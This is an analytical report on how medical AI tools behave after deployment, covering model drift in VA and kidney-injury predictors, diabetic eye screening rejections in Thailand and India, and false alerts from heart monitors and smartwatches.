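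| Date of score | Average predicted risk | Actual rate of hospitalisation or death | Sensitivity | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 48% | 18.3% |
| December 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 48% | 18.7% |
| December 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 47% | 18.4% |
| December 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 50% | 15.7% |
| December 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 48% | 14.3% |

AUROC stayed stable, but the false positive rate rose from 8.5% in the first row to 8.8% in the last. In a population this large, that meant 18,288 more veterans were wrongly flagged.

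Nearly all of the fall in PPV came from the lower outcome rate, although Kolla and colleagues describe it as worse performance. A percentile threshold always flags 10% of veterans, so PPV equals sensitivity times the outcome rate, divided by 0.10. If sensitivity had stayed at its 2016 level, the lower outcome rate would still have brought PPV down to 14.4%. The score continued to identify about the same share of the veterans who had the outcome.

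The cause of the lower outcome rate is less clear. Kolla and colleagues link the drift mainly to the pandemic and found no significant change before 2019. But neither of their two shorter comparison periods, 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020, covers the change from December 2018 to December 2019, when PPV fell the most. The outcomes for December 2019 were complete by March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning to disrupt American hospitals. The pandemic can hardly be the main reason for that drop, though it may well explain the smaller one that followed.

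When a model's probabilities have become too high, the usual first repair is recalibration, which adjusts only the probabilities. Standard recalibration would do little here because it doesn't change patients' percentile ranks, so the model would flag the same veterans. The VA would have to flag fewer people or, to find half the cases, accept the lower PPV.

The VA tracks how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms of serious illness. Among high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit, the share who neither went into hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69% in two years. This makes the number of high-risk veterans receiving palliative care a less reliable measure of care for the sickest patients. The extra visits may still have helped, since someone can need palliative care and stay out of hospital, perhaps because of it.

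### Kidney injury at a hospital in Kansas

A model's ranking can also get worse with time. In *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022) trained gradient-boosted trees to predict acute kidney injury, using records of 141,696 adult inpatients at the University of Kansas Medical Center. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors detect from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The model was trained on patients from 2010 and 2011 and tested separately on each year from 2012 to 2017. For comparison, they trained a new model on each of those later years.

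The fresh model did better in nearly all cases, and its advantage grew roughly in a straight line as the old one aged, though it never exceeded 0.051 in AUROC. The drift also depended on the severity of the injury:

- For injury of any severity, with only a quarter of the new data for retraining, the old model beat the fresh one until 2014 and then fell behind. With all the new data, the fresh model won every year.
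- For moderate or severe injury, a quarter of the new data was enough for the fresh model to win in every year except 2012.
- For severe injury alone, the two performed about equally well once the fresh model had all the new data.

The last result is weaker evidence than it appears because each year's test set contained only about 35 to 50 patients with severe injury, too few to reveal a small difference.

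Retraining on too little data can therefore make a model worse. Zhang and colleagues updated the old model with new records, trained another from scratch, and used a regression to weight the two. The combination performed best in every comparison, but they did not test it against simpler repairs such as recalibration, or at another hospital. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a later kidney-injury study that also found uneven drift and an improvement from updating.

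Other models have lost accuracy at very different rates. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) built replicas of commercial sepsis models from a public hospital database. Over a decade, the AUROC of the worst affected replica fell from 0.729 to 0.525, which is close to chance. By contrast, *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* found hardly any change in performance from 2022 to 2023, with or without retraining, during a period when resistance rates were fairly stable.

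*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* and *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed several years of emergency visits to compare a fixed model with one retrained regularly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year's data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on data from 2018.

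| Prediction | AUROC with old training data | AUROC with recent training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children's emergency admissions in 2024 | 0.799 | 0.838 (retrained weekly) |
| Admissions from emergency triage, average for 2018–2023 | 0.875 | 0.893 (retrained every six months) |
| Deaths in Hong Kong intensive care in 2018 | 0.852 (trained on 2008) | 0.878 (trained on 2017) |

Using ten-year-old data lowered the Hong Kong model's performance by less than 0.03. The children's model declined more in five years. Its forecasts of how many beds the hospital would need worsened most, with their daily error rising from 2.7 to 10.6. Monthly retraining worked about as well as weekly retraining, so a hospital gains little by updating a model more than once a month.

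### What monitoring can detect

A hospital can watch a model's inputs from the first day. Guan and colleagues write the check as a comparison between a reference period and the present:

δ(P_ref(X), P_cur(X)) > ε

Here δ measures how far apart the two input distributions are, and ε is the distance at which the hospital wants an alarm. The same check works on the model's outputs, and neither check requires knowing patient outcomes. Once those outcomes are known, the hospital can also compare AUROC, or another performance measure, with its value when the model was first validated.

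The Mayo Clinic monitors the inputs and outputs of Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. Faust, Wilson and colleagues describe the monitoring dashboard in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*. It compares the model's 126 inputs and its risk scores from the last two weeks with the training data. A team member checks it twice a week, usually for five to ten minutes. The dashboard once showed a gradual fall in blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Doctors were still ordering the test, but the laboratory had adopted a new code for it that the model didn't recognise. The team fixed the fault by linking the new code to the old input.

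This kind of monitoring is good at finding broken data feeds, but it misses concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, if the inputs look the same as before. In the veterans' data, for example, the average predicted risk stayed at 3.9% between December 2018 and December 2019 while the actual rate fell by a fifth, so a chart of average scores would not have shown the change. The VA could detect it only after waiting 90 days for outcomes, and for a model that predicts five-year survival, the wait would be five years.

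Alarms that detect shifts in a model's inputs can also suggest the wrong cause of drift. Kolla and colleagues found large shifts in 19 of the score's inputs, including clinic visits, telehealth and laboratory results. When they retrained the model without the inputs they had linked to the drift, the drift was just as large.

A hospital that tracks only AUROC may be late to notice that a model is getting worse, even if it has outcome data. In the four systems that Kopanitsa followed, calibration (the match between predicted and actual risk) deteriorated well before AUROC did, and missing or late inputs often increased before either declined. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven kidney-injury models in which the ranking of patients by risk stayed stable while the predicted probabilities became inaccurate.

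### When the model changes the outcome

All these checks assume that the outcome is independent of the prediction. Once staff act on a model, that stops being true. Say a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would die without extra care, and the extra care saves 20 of them. The records then show 20 deaths among 100 flagged patients, a PPV of 20%, where the same model running silently would have scored 40%. The better the staff respond, the worse the model appears. (Sepsis alerts can err in the other direction, by helping to create the cases they predict.)

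Retraining on these records makes the problem worse. The 20 survivors had the inputs of very sick patients but the outcomes of healthy ones, so the new model learns to underestimate the risk those inputs indicate. It gives the next such patient a lower score, and that patient may not get the extra care.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai used 130,000 intensive care admissions to simulate what happens when models are retrained or added after staff have begun acting on predictions, according to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*. After one round of retraining, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, with sensitivity held at 90%. Using one model can also distort the data used to train another. A mortality model built after a kidney-injury model had come into use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the two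 ran side by side, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, according to I.M. Matters (2023). The size of these losses depends on how strongly staff respond to a prediction and how well the treatment works, and a simulation has to assume both.

The good results for updating come from the Kansas study and the emergency department simulations, which retrained on past records and did not account for staff acting on the predictions. They show how much retraining helps when conditions change for reasons unrelated to the model. A hospital whose staff follow the model closely should expect a smaller benefit.

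The veterans' data allow a rough check for the effect. The outcome rate fell during the first year of version 2.5's use, and extra care for flagged veterans could in principle have caused this. If it did, the rate should have fallen most among those veterans. But hospitalisations and deaths fell by about 15% in the top tenth and by about 24% in everyone else, so the score's own influence was probably not the main cause.

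Vaid's team recommends recording how and when predictions influence care, since most of the proposed remedies depend on that information. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes a more direct solution, in which a hospital withholds the score for some patients and trains the next version only on them. Their outcomes show what happens without the model. These patients lose whatever benefit the score brings, but a smaller group makes the update less accurate for everyone else, so the paper calculates the group size that minimises the total harm. A hospital that believes its model saves lives will find it hard to withhold the score from anyone. Without such a group, though, the hospital can't easily distinguish a model that has stopped working from one that is preventing the events it predicts.

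## Diabetic eye screening in Thai clinics

As a precaution, Google designed its diabetic eye screening software to give no grade when a photograph is too poor to judge. This worked as designed in Thai clinics, but it led to patients making trips that many of them probably did not need.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can lead to blindness if it isn't treated in time. To screen for it, a nurse photographs the retina through the pupil. The software grades the disease as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage), or rejects the photograph as ungradable. It also checks for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

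Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. Most of the patients live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). That paper tested Google's software on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the software's sensitivity in that test as 96.9% and its specificity as 95.6% for moderate or worse retinopathy. But every photograph in the Thai test was gradable, so the test did not measure how often a busy clinic can produce a usable photograph.

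### Eleven clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied the software in use at eleven Thai clinics. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) describes how the team visited the clinics regularly over eight months, watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses. A separate study measured accuracy at the same time. Nobody deliberately varied the lighting or internet speed, so the fieldwork can show what caused trouble but not how many rejections each cause produced.

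The software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Several conditions contributed to these rejections and made one another worse.

A clinic without a dark room gets worse pictures from the same camera because the camera photographs the retina through the pupil, which narrows in bright light. An undilated pupil can leave shadows or dark areas in the picture, according to the University of Rochester Medical Center's *Quick Guide to Successful Photos*, which advises photographers to turn down the room lights or have the patient close both eyes for a few moments. Eye drops would widen the pupil more reliably, but the Thai programme photographs patients without them (Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2020, *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening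 Program*).

The nurses also had little time. They were screening dozens of patients an hour, and even a short wait for each patient's pupils to widen adds up to a long delay.

Google had trained the model on high-quality images and set a minimum quality for the photographs the model would grade. A blur or dark patch might hide a sign of disease, so withholding a grade is a reasonable precaution. Clinicians differ in what they consider gradable, depending on their equipment and experience, and some will judge from the parts of the retina they can see.

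Slow internet was a separate problem because the software ran in the cloud, and the nurse had to upload each photograph and wait for the result. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 in the first two hours. Better lighting would not have fixed this, because good photographs also had to be uploaded over the slow connection. Each retake presumably meant another upload, which lengthened the queue further.

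### Who bore the cost of a rejection

Before the software arrived, nurses usually emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. The answers came back one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and usually had a recommendation within days. Beede and colleagues describe this system as slow and uneven, but patients could stay at home while a specialist looked at their photographs.

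The study protocol at first referred every patient with an ungradable photograph to an ophthalmologist. The patient had to go to another clinic on another day, which is hard for someone who can't easily take time off work or has no car. Suppose the software rejects the photographs of 21 patients in 100, and one patient in ten has disease that threatens sight, about the rate that Brant and colleagues found in India. If the rejected patients are no sicker than the others, about 19 of the 21 travel to learn that diabetes is not threatening their sight. (Some will still benefit, because a cataract can spoil a photograph and also needs an eye doctor.)

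The rejections also made more work for nurses, who spent time retaking or editing photographs. They were frustrated when the protocol required them to refer patients whose eyes looked healthy to them. Several had hoped the software would help them prove their readings to doctors who dismissed them. "They don't believe us," one nurse said. When the software rejected a photograph, these nurses had no result to show a doctor.

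None of this would appear in a standard accuracy test. Such tests usually exclude ungradable photographs when calculating sensitivity and specificity, so a developer can raise both by rejecting more photographs, which creates more work for the clinic.

The researchers responded by having eye specialists review ungradable photographs together with the patient's medical records. Patients then had to travel only if the specialist thought it necessary. Beede reports that this reduced unnecessary travel and missed work, but gives no figures. The change also returned to specialists some of the work that the software was supposed to do for them.

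### Grading poor photographs instead

An alternative to rejecting poor photographs is to grade every photograph and accept more mistakes. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) compared two commercial systems, neither of them Google's, at a German diabetes centre. IDx-DR gives no grade for a poor photograph, while RetCAD warns about poor quality but still gives a score. The centre photographed 1,716 patients without using eye drops to dilate their pupils, and an ophthalmologist then examined each of them with their pupils dilated. Of them, 313 had moderate or severe retinopathy.

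The table assumes that a clinic refers everyone with a positive result and everyone without a result.

| Software and referral rule | Patients referred | Moderate or severe cases missed | Of these, severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDx-DR | 900 | 18 | 2 |
| RetCAD, manufacturer's threshold | 369 | 80 | 13 |
| RetCAD, lower threshold | 766 | 15 | 2 |

With IDx-DR, 571 of the 900 referrals came from missing, incomplete or rejected photographs, and only 329 from signs of disease. RetCAD at its normal threshold would spare 531 patients a referral but miss 62 more cases, or about one for every nine referrals avoided. The extra missed cases are a serious drawback, since half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years, according to Brant and colleagues.

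Grading poor photographs explains only some of RetCAD's additional misses, though. RetCAD gave a quality warning for only 120 patients, too few to account for most of them. When Poschkamp and colleagues lowered its referral threshold, it missed slightly fewer cases than IDx-DR and referred 134 fewer patients. They chose the new threshold using the same patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on others. Still, a clinic may be able to grade poor photographs without missing much more disease if it refers patients at a lower score.

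The German data also show that a clinic can't treat a rejected photograph as a sign of health. Based on the study's counts, about 23% of patients without an IDx-DR result had moderate or severe disease, compared with 16% of those with one. The Thai nurses may have been right about the photographs that annoyed them, but it would have been dangerous to send home everyone whose photograph was rejected.

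The benefit of a specialist's second look depends on why the software rejected the photographs. At a German centre, an ophthalmologist could assess photographs from 1,217 patients, only 72 more than IDx-DR could. In India, Google's software rejected 20.9% of photographs, while human graders rejected only 13.1%. Specialist review could therefore spare a fair number of Indian patients a journey, but most of the German patients whose photographs were rejected would have needed another photograph or an examination anyway.

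### Later studies in Thailand

In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested the software on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand. The software's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who read the same photographs. Specificity was about 95% for both.

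These results don't show that the problems from the field study had been solved. The screening ran from December 2018 to March 2020, so it ended before Beede and colleagues published. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, a figure that combines referrals for eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable photographs. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review, reports that 8% to 39% of photographs in this study were rejected. If that is the range between clinics, as seems likely, the software could be a minor nuisance in some clinics and nearly unworkable in others.

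In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), a commentary on the study, Yuan and Lee accepted the accuracy results but called the practical benefits "implied but unproven". One supposed benefit was that patients who get results immediately are more likely to attend their referral appointments. They also pointed out that finding more disease helps little if the local health system can't treat it.

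*The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) reports a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of referred patients went to their appointment when they got an AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they waited for human grading. Even with an immediate result, nearly half of the patients did not go, and slow internet could remove the advantage by delaying the result.

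In Thailand, Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy*, built a cloud platform that combined grading, specialist review and the tracking of referrals. A community hospital used AI and human graders in alternate weeks for 32 weeks. In the AI weeks:

- The software referred 201 of 645 patients (31.2%).
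- A retinal specialist who checked the photographs remotely agreed with 129 of those referrals.
- Of the 129 patients, 115 (89.1%) went to their appointment.
- Among the 444 patients the software did not refer, the specialist found five missed cases.

The platform ran without a failure or interruption, so a cloud system can work reliably in a Thai community hospital. But this was one hospital, and the researchers had redesigned the whole workflow around the software. The comparison with human graders is also weak evidence about whether patients attend referrals. In the weeks when humans graded the images, staff referred only 11 patients at the time of screening, and eight of them went. Another 164 received a later appointment with a visiting ophthalmologist, who examined 116 of them.

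### After 600,000 patients in India

Hassidim and Chou (2026) report in *Google Research at The Check Up* that Google and its partners in India, Thailand and Australia had provided more than a million screenings by March 2026. They say patients can get a result in as little as two minutes, but give no accuracy or rejection rate for these screenings.

The most detailed figures come from Brant and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google or its sister company Verily. After the software had screened about 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, they sampled photographs taken of 4,537 patients at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The software graded four of the severe cases as moderate, but those patients still got a referral.

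The software missed none of the 146 severe cases in the sample, but that is too few cases to establish a miss rate of zero. If the true miss rate were 1%, a sample this size would still produce no misses nearly one time in four. Brant and colleagues also kept only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. Even so, after years of routine use, the software clearly read usable photographs well.

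This result can't be generalized to other products. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested several AI systems in India and found sensitivities from 60% to 98% and specificities from 14% to 96%. At a specificity of 14%, the software flags 86 of every 100 healthy people, so it hardly reduces the specialists' work.

Photograph quality remained a problem for Google's software in India, where the software rejected 947 of 4,537 photographs (20.9%), more than the 674 in which it found moderate or worse retinopathy. That rejection rate is close to the one in the Thai field study, though the comparison is rough because the patients and cameras differed. The software rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger patients, possibly because older people more often have cloudy lenses and pupils that don't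 open fully.

Google could lower the rejection rate by relaxing the quality standard, and Brant and colleagues say that each institution could in principle have its own setting. They kept the standard strict to protect the accuracy of the grades. Staff at the Indian clinics instead took up to three pictures of each eye and, if all failed, used eye drops to widen the pupils and tried again. Because the researchers sampled one photograph per patient, the 20.9% may include failed attempts that a better picture later replaced, so the share of patients who never received a grade could be lower.

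An American clinic using IDx-DR measured the effect of the drops. According to *Reliable AI System for DR Screening*, a summary from the American Academy of Ophthalmology, staff dilated the pupils only of patients whose first photographs had failed. The share of patients with gradable photographs rose from 61.9% to 93.5% among those under 70, and from 31.0% to 85.3% among older patients. About one older patient in seven still had no gradable photograph and needed an eye doctor. Drops take time to work and blur vision for some hours, which is a burden in a crowded clinic, but usually a much smaller one than a 100 km journey.

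## Heart monitors and noisy signals

Many heart monitors record for days or years with nobody watching to catch a poor signal and repeat the recording, as a nurse can with a blurred photograph of the retina. Software has to work out which spikes in the signal are heartbeats.

Each beat starts with an electrical wave that spreads through the heart muscle. Electrodes measure the small voltage this produces, and the ECG plots it over time. The tallest spike, the R wave, appears as the main pumping chambers contract, and monitoring software counts beats by detecting R waves. The quality of the signal depends a good deal on the equipment:

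- For a full hospital ECG, trained staff place ten electrodes on the chest and limbs of a patient who lies still. The recording shows the heart from twelve angles, called leads. A bedside monitor has fewer electrodes but records continuously.
- A watch or handheld device usually records a single lead for about 30 seconds, while the user touches it with both hands or wears it on one wrist and touches it with the other hand.
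- An implanted monitor, or loop recorder, is about a third the size of an AAA battery and sits under the skin of the chest. It can record for several years, but its electrodes are only a few centimetres apart.

Doctors implant these monitors mainly in people who have had unexplained faints, or strokes that atrial fibrillation (AF) may have caused. In AF, the upper chambers of the heart quiver and the pulse becomes irregular. El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues (2026), in *From wrist to heart*, link AF to 20–30% of strokes caused by a blocked artery.

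### False beats and missing beats

Movement shifts the electrodes, a loose strap breaks contact with the skin, and muscles produce their own electrical signals. Muscle noise is hard to filter out because it shares frequencies with the heart's signal. *A Paralleled Multi-Task Learning-Based Framework for Single-Lead ECG Fine-Grained Noise Localization* gives the ECG's frequency range as 0.05 to 45 Hz, and muscle noise starts at around 20 Hz.

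An implanted Medtronic monitor reports a pause if it detects no beat for three seconds, according to *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis of Arrhythmia Detection and Therapeutic Interventions*. If a patient's heart beats once a second and two R waves in a row are too weak to detect, the monitor measures a three-second gap and reports a pause that never happened. If the heart instead stops for four seconds and a chest muscle twitches halfway through, the monitor may count the twitch as a beat, measure two gaps of two seconds each and report nothing.

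A heart monitor can miss real heartbeats, which engineers call undersensing, or count interference as heartbeats, which they call oversensing. Correcting one error tends to cause the other, because amplifying a weak heartbeat also amplifies the interference. A stronger signal reduces both. *Clinical evaluation of a small implantable cardiac monitor* tested a Biotronik model that picks up taller R waves than its predecessor, and 97.2% of its slow-heartbeat alerts were correct, compared with 41% for the older model.

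Heart monitors often raise false alarms because they miss beats. Across monitors from four manufacturers, 46.8% of reported pauses were false and came from such undersensing, according to DAIC's *New Study Uncovers Why False Positives Persist in AI-Equipped Implantable Cardiac Monitors* (2026). The analysis came from Implicity, which sells software that filters such alerts. But a cleaner signal would not remove every false alarm. In *Accuracy of implantable loop recorders*, Kamsani, Middeldorp and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the false atrial fibrillation alerts from Biotronik's monitors came from extra heartbeats, which are real but can mislead the software if it doesn't recognise them. Noise or oversensing contributed to about 14% of the false alerts.

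A false beat in a monitor mostly wastes staff time, but in an implanted defibrillator it can trigger a shock that hurts the patient. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reports that 48 of 706 patients received an inappropriate shock, and signals from outside the heart caused 30 of the 74 episodes.

### What Medtronic's filter removes

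Medtronic's LINQ monitors send suspicious episodes to the company's network, where a neural network called AccuRhythm AI checks those labelled as atrial fibrillation (AF) or pauses. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the neural network classifies each episode as either "false" or "true or uncertain". Clinicians no longer see the false ones among their alerts. Some episodes bypass the filter, including AF lasting more than an hour, pauses in patients who seldom have them, and episodes that coincide with symptoms.

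The company publishes these results in Medtronic's *AccuRhythm AI algorithms*:

| | LINQ II | Reveal LINQ (older model) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False AF alerts removed | 88.2% | 89.5% |
| False pause alerts removed | 97.4% | 78.4% |
| True AF alerts kept | 99% | 98.2% |
| True pause alerts kept | 100% | 99.9% |

For every 1,000 true AF alerts, the filter discards about 10 on the newer model and 18 on the older one. The LINQ II figures come from 1,856 AF episodes and 2,766 pauses, all of which the implant had already detected (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*). The filter can't recover episodes that the implant missed, such as a pause missed because of a muscle twitch, so the share of all AF episodes or pauses that reaches a doctor is lower than the table suggests.

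A patient whose AF alert is lost may still be diagnosed, since AF tends to recur. *Implantable cardiac monitors*, a test of Biotronik's comparable software, found that it rejected 15 of 708 true episodes. Of the 15 patients affected, 12 had another episode of the same kind that the software accepted, either earlier or within three days. Losing an alert for a rare pause is more worrying, because a single pause may be the only explanation for a faint. That is presumably why Medtronic lets infrequent pauses bypass its filter.

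The gain looks smaller outside the company's own tests. *Optimising implantable loop recorder alerts with artificial intelligence* (Arabia, Calvi and colleagues, 2025) studied 800 patients with LINQ monitors and found that the filter cut false pause alerts by 62% and false AF alerts by 33%. All the remaining false alerts came from patients whose R waves measured less than 0.4 millivolts, so where the doctor places the implant still matters.

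Kamsani and colleagues found a positive predictive value (PPV) of only 0.56 across all types of LINQ II alerts. Their data end in March 2023, before a July 2023 upgrade to the filter that removes false atrial fibrillation alerts. According to Medtronic (2023), the upgrade raised the share of these false alerts removed from 74.1% to 88.2%. It would not have helped with slow-heartbeat alerts, which the filter doesn't check. Those alerts had a PPV of 0.36, mainly because the monitor failed to detect some beats.

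In Scotland, Alexander and colleagues compared alerts from 445 patients before and after four hospitals switched the filter on. Staff reviewed 4,261 alerts before and 2,509 after, a fall of 1,752. The filter removed only 1,007 alerts, so over 40% of the fall had some other cause. About 7% of the patients produced more than 90% of the alerts, so a change in a few of them could easily shift the total. The paper describes 12 months of follow-up from May 2025, but it appeared in April 2026, before 12 months had passed. The researchers estimated that the filter saved roughly four hours of staff time a week. They did not examine what happened to the patients or report how many of the 1,007 removed alerts were real episodes.

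### Sixteen reports of missed rhythms

Medtronic warns in its product information that the filter may wrongly classify a true episode as false and suppress it. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found at least 16 reports to the FDA claiming that the company's AI-assisted monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None mentioned an injury. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16, that the device had missed only one event and that no patient was harmed. It said some of the others involved data display problems, but it declined to explain fully what had happened in each.

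Medtronic's account is plausible, because people who file such reports often can't tell whether the implant, the filter or the display was at fault, and some missed events have nothing to do with AI or noise. For example, Medtronic's *Reveal LINQ with TruRhythm* (2021) describes an electrical reset that left some monitors unable to report pauses, although their settings still showed the function as on. But Medtronic is judging its own product, and outsiders can't check its count without the details. Its answer to Reuters also doesn't make clear whether the implant or the filter missed the one event.

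Neither 16 nor one is a good measure of how often the filter hides a real event. If 10,000 patients with a LINQ II each had one true AF alert a year, a filter that wrongly suppressed 1% of them would hide 100 alerts a year. Clinicians would report few of these, because they would learn of a suppressed episode only if something else, such as another ECG, revealed it.

Without AI, people would have to check the signals, and they also miss events. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* covered 14,606 patients who wore external monitors for an average of two weeks. AI from a company other than Medtronic missed critical rhythm disturbances in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, while technicians missed them in 44.3. That result can't be applied to Medtronic's filter, but it is a reason not to simply switch such software off.

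### How accuracy falls as noise rises

*Single-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Classification Based on Peak-Enhanced Attention Network* tested the effect of noise by adding simulated muscle noise and body movement to clean recordings. When the noise was as strong as the heart signal, the model's F1 score for atrial fibrillation fell from 0.857 to 0.795. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

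*Development and Validation of a Real-Time Service Model for Noise Removal* found a far larger drop in performance for a model that classifies individual heartbeats. The model's average F1 score fell from 99.1% on clean data to 25.0% on noisy data. The score for normal beats stayed above 85%, so the model must have done very badly on the abnormal beats that monitoring is meant to detect. Using software to remove the noise before classification brought the average back up to 95.7%.

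The two studies used different tasks and noise, so the gap between their results doesn't show which model is more robust. Cleaning the signal also helps with real recordings. El-Medany and colleagues cite a study of an armband ECG in which cleaning raised beat-detection accuracy from 61% to 92%. They caution that such studies seldom check whether a cleaner signal leads to fewer false alerts or better care.

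### Accuracy without the unreadable recordings

Watches often give no result for a poor recording, and leaving those recordings out raises a study's published sensitivity, as it does with ungradable photographs in eye screening. Write TP for the AF cases that the watch detects, FN for those it calls normal and U for those it leaves unclassified:

Sensitivity without unreadable recordings = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

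Sensitivity with them = TP ÷ (TP + FN + U)

In *Clinical evaluation of a spot-check ECG for the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation*, the Masimo W1 watch detected atrial fibrillation (AF) in 148 of 165 people who had it, classified one as normal and left 16 unclassified. The published sensitivity of 99.3% (148 ÷ 149) leaves out the 16 unclassified readings. When they are counted, a person with AF who took one reading had an 89.7% chance of a correct result (148 ÷ 165). Even this figure excludes some people whose heart rate was out of range or whose reading came back as "noise".

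*Detection of Arrhythmias Using Smartwatches* gives both figures for an Apple Watch study of 734 patients, and *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch* gives them for a Withings watch.

| Watch | Sensitivity without unclassified recordings | Sensitivity with them counted as misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masimo W1 | 99.3% | 89.7% |
| Apple Watch | 88% | 69% |
| Withings | 96% | 77% |

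The Apple Watch's specificity also fell, from 98% to 81%. Counting every unclassified recording as an error is harsh, since the user can try again and hasn't been falsely reassured. But leaving these recordings out skews the results, because they aren't a random sample. The Withings watch returned "noise" for 13 of the 100 patients with AF and for at most one of the 113 with a normal rhythm.

Some watches don't classify recordings above a certain heart rate, even when the signal is clean, and AF often makes the heart race. In *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*, experts found AF in 57% of the recordings that an Apple Watch had labelled only "high heart rate". The number of unclassified recordings also depends on the software. In *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings*, the manufacturers' algorithms for four devices labelled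 16% of recordings inconclusive, compared with 1.2% for another algorithm on the same recordings.

The exclusions can be much larger when people move about. *Accuracy and Usability of a Novel Algorithm for Detection of Irregular Pulse* tested a watch that measures the pulse with light instead of an ECG. It reports 98% accuracy, but only on the 314 of 2,538 half-minute segments that were free of noise, so the watch's accuracy on the other seven-eighths is unknown.

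Doctors can often read a tracing that the software can't. Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) pooled 18 studies in *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* and found that sensitivity for atrial fibrillation (AF) was 96% when trained staff read the recordings and 86% when algorithms did. Less practised readers do worse. In *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, 196 primary care doctors recognised only 74% of AF tracings, and interference in the signal made errors more likely.

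### Heart attacks and a "normal sinus rhythm"

Reports that the FDA received between 2015 and 2021 include five cases in which a consumer ECG device gave the result "normal sinus rhythm" to someone having a heart attack. One person, who had a completely blocked coronary artery, delayed seeking emergency care because the device "said nothing was wrong", and believed the delay had probably made the damage worse. Another called an ambulance anyway, two minutes after taking a reading. Of the other three, one did not delay, one may have, and the report doesn't make clear whether the third did.

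The device in these reports would have given the same result with a perfectly clean signal. Sinus rhythm means the heart's natural pacemaker is setting the beat, which can remain true while a blocked artery deprives part of the heart muscle of blood. A heart attack may change the shape of the trace between beats, but often only in leads that a consumer device doesn't record. The device could detect several rhythm disturbances, but its label stated that it did not detect heart attacks.

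The manufacturer attributed the events to user error. That is correct by the label's terms, but someone with chest pain is unlikely to remember the difference between a rhythm disturbance and a heart attack, and "normal" is easy to misread. Better electrodes or noise filters would not help, but a warning on the result screen that the test can't rule out a heart attack might, because users would see it while deciding whether to call for help.

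### Pulse oximeters

A sensor can also be wrong while its signal looks clean. A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the fingertip, estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. It misses low oxygen more often in Black patients than in white ones because it is more likely to read too high on darker skin.

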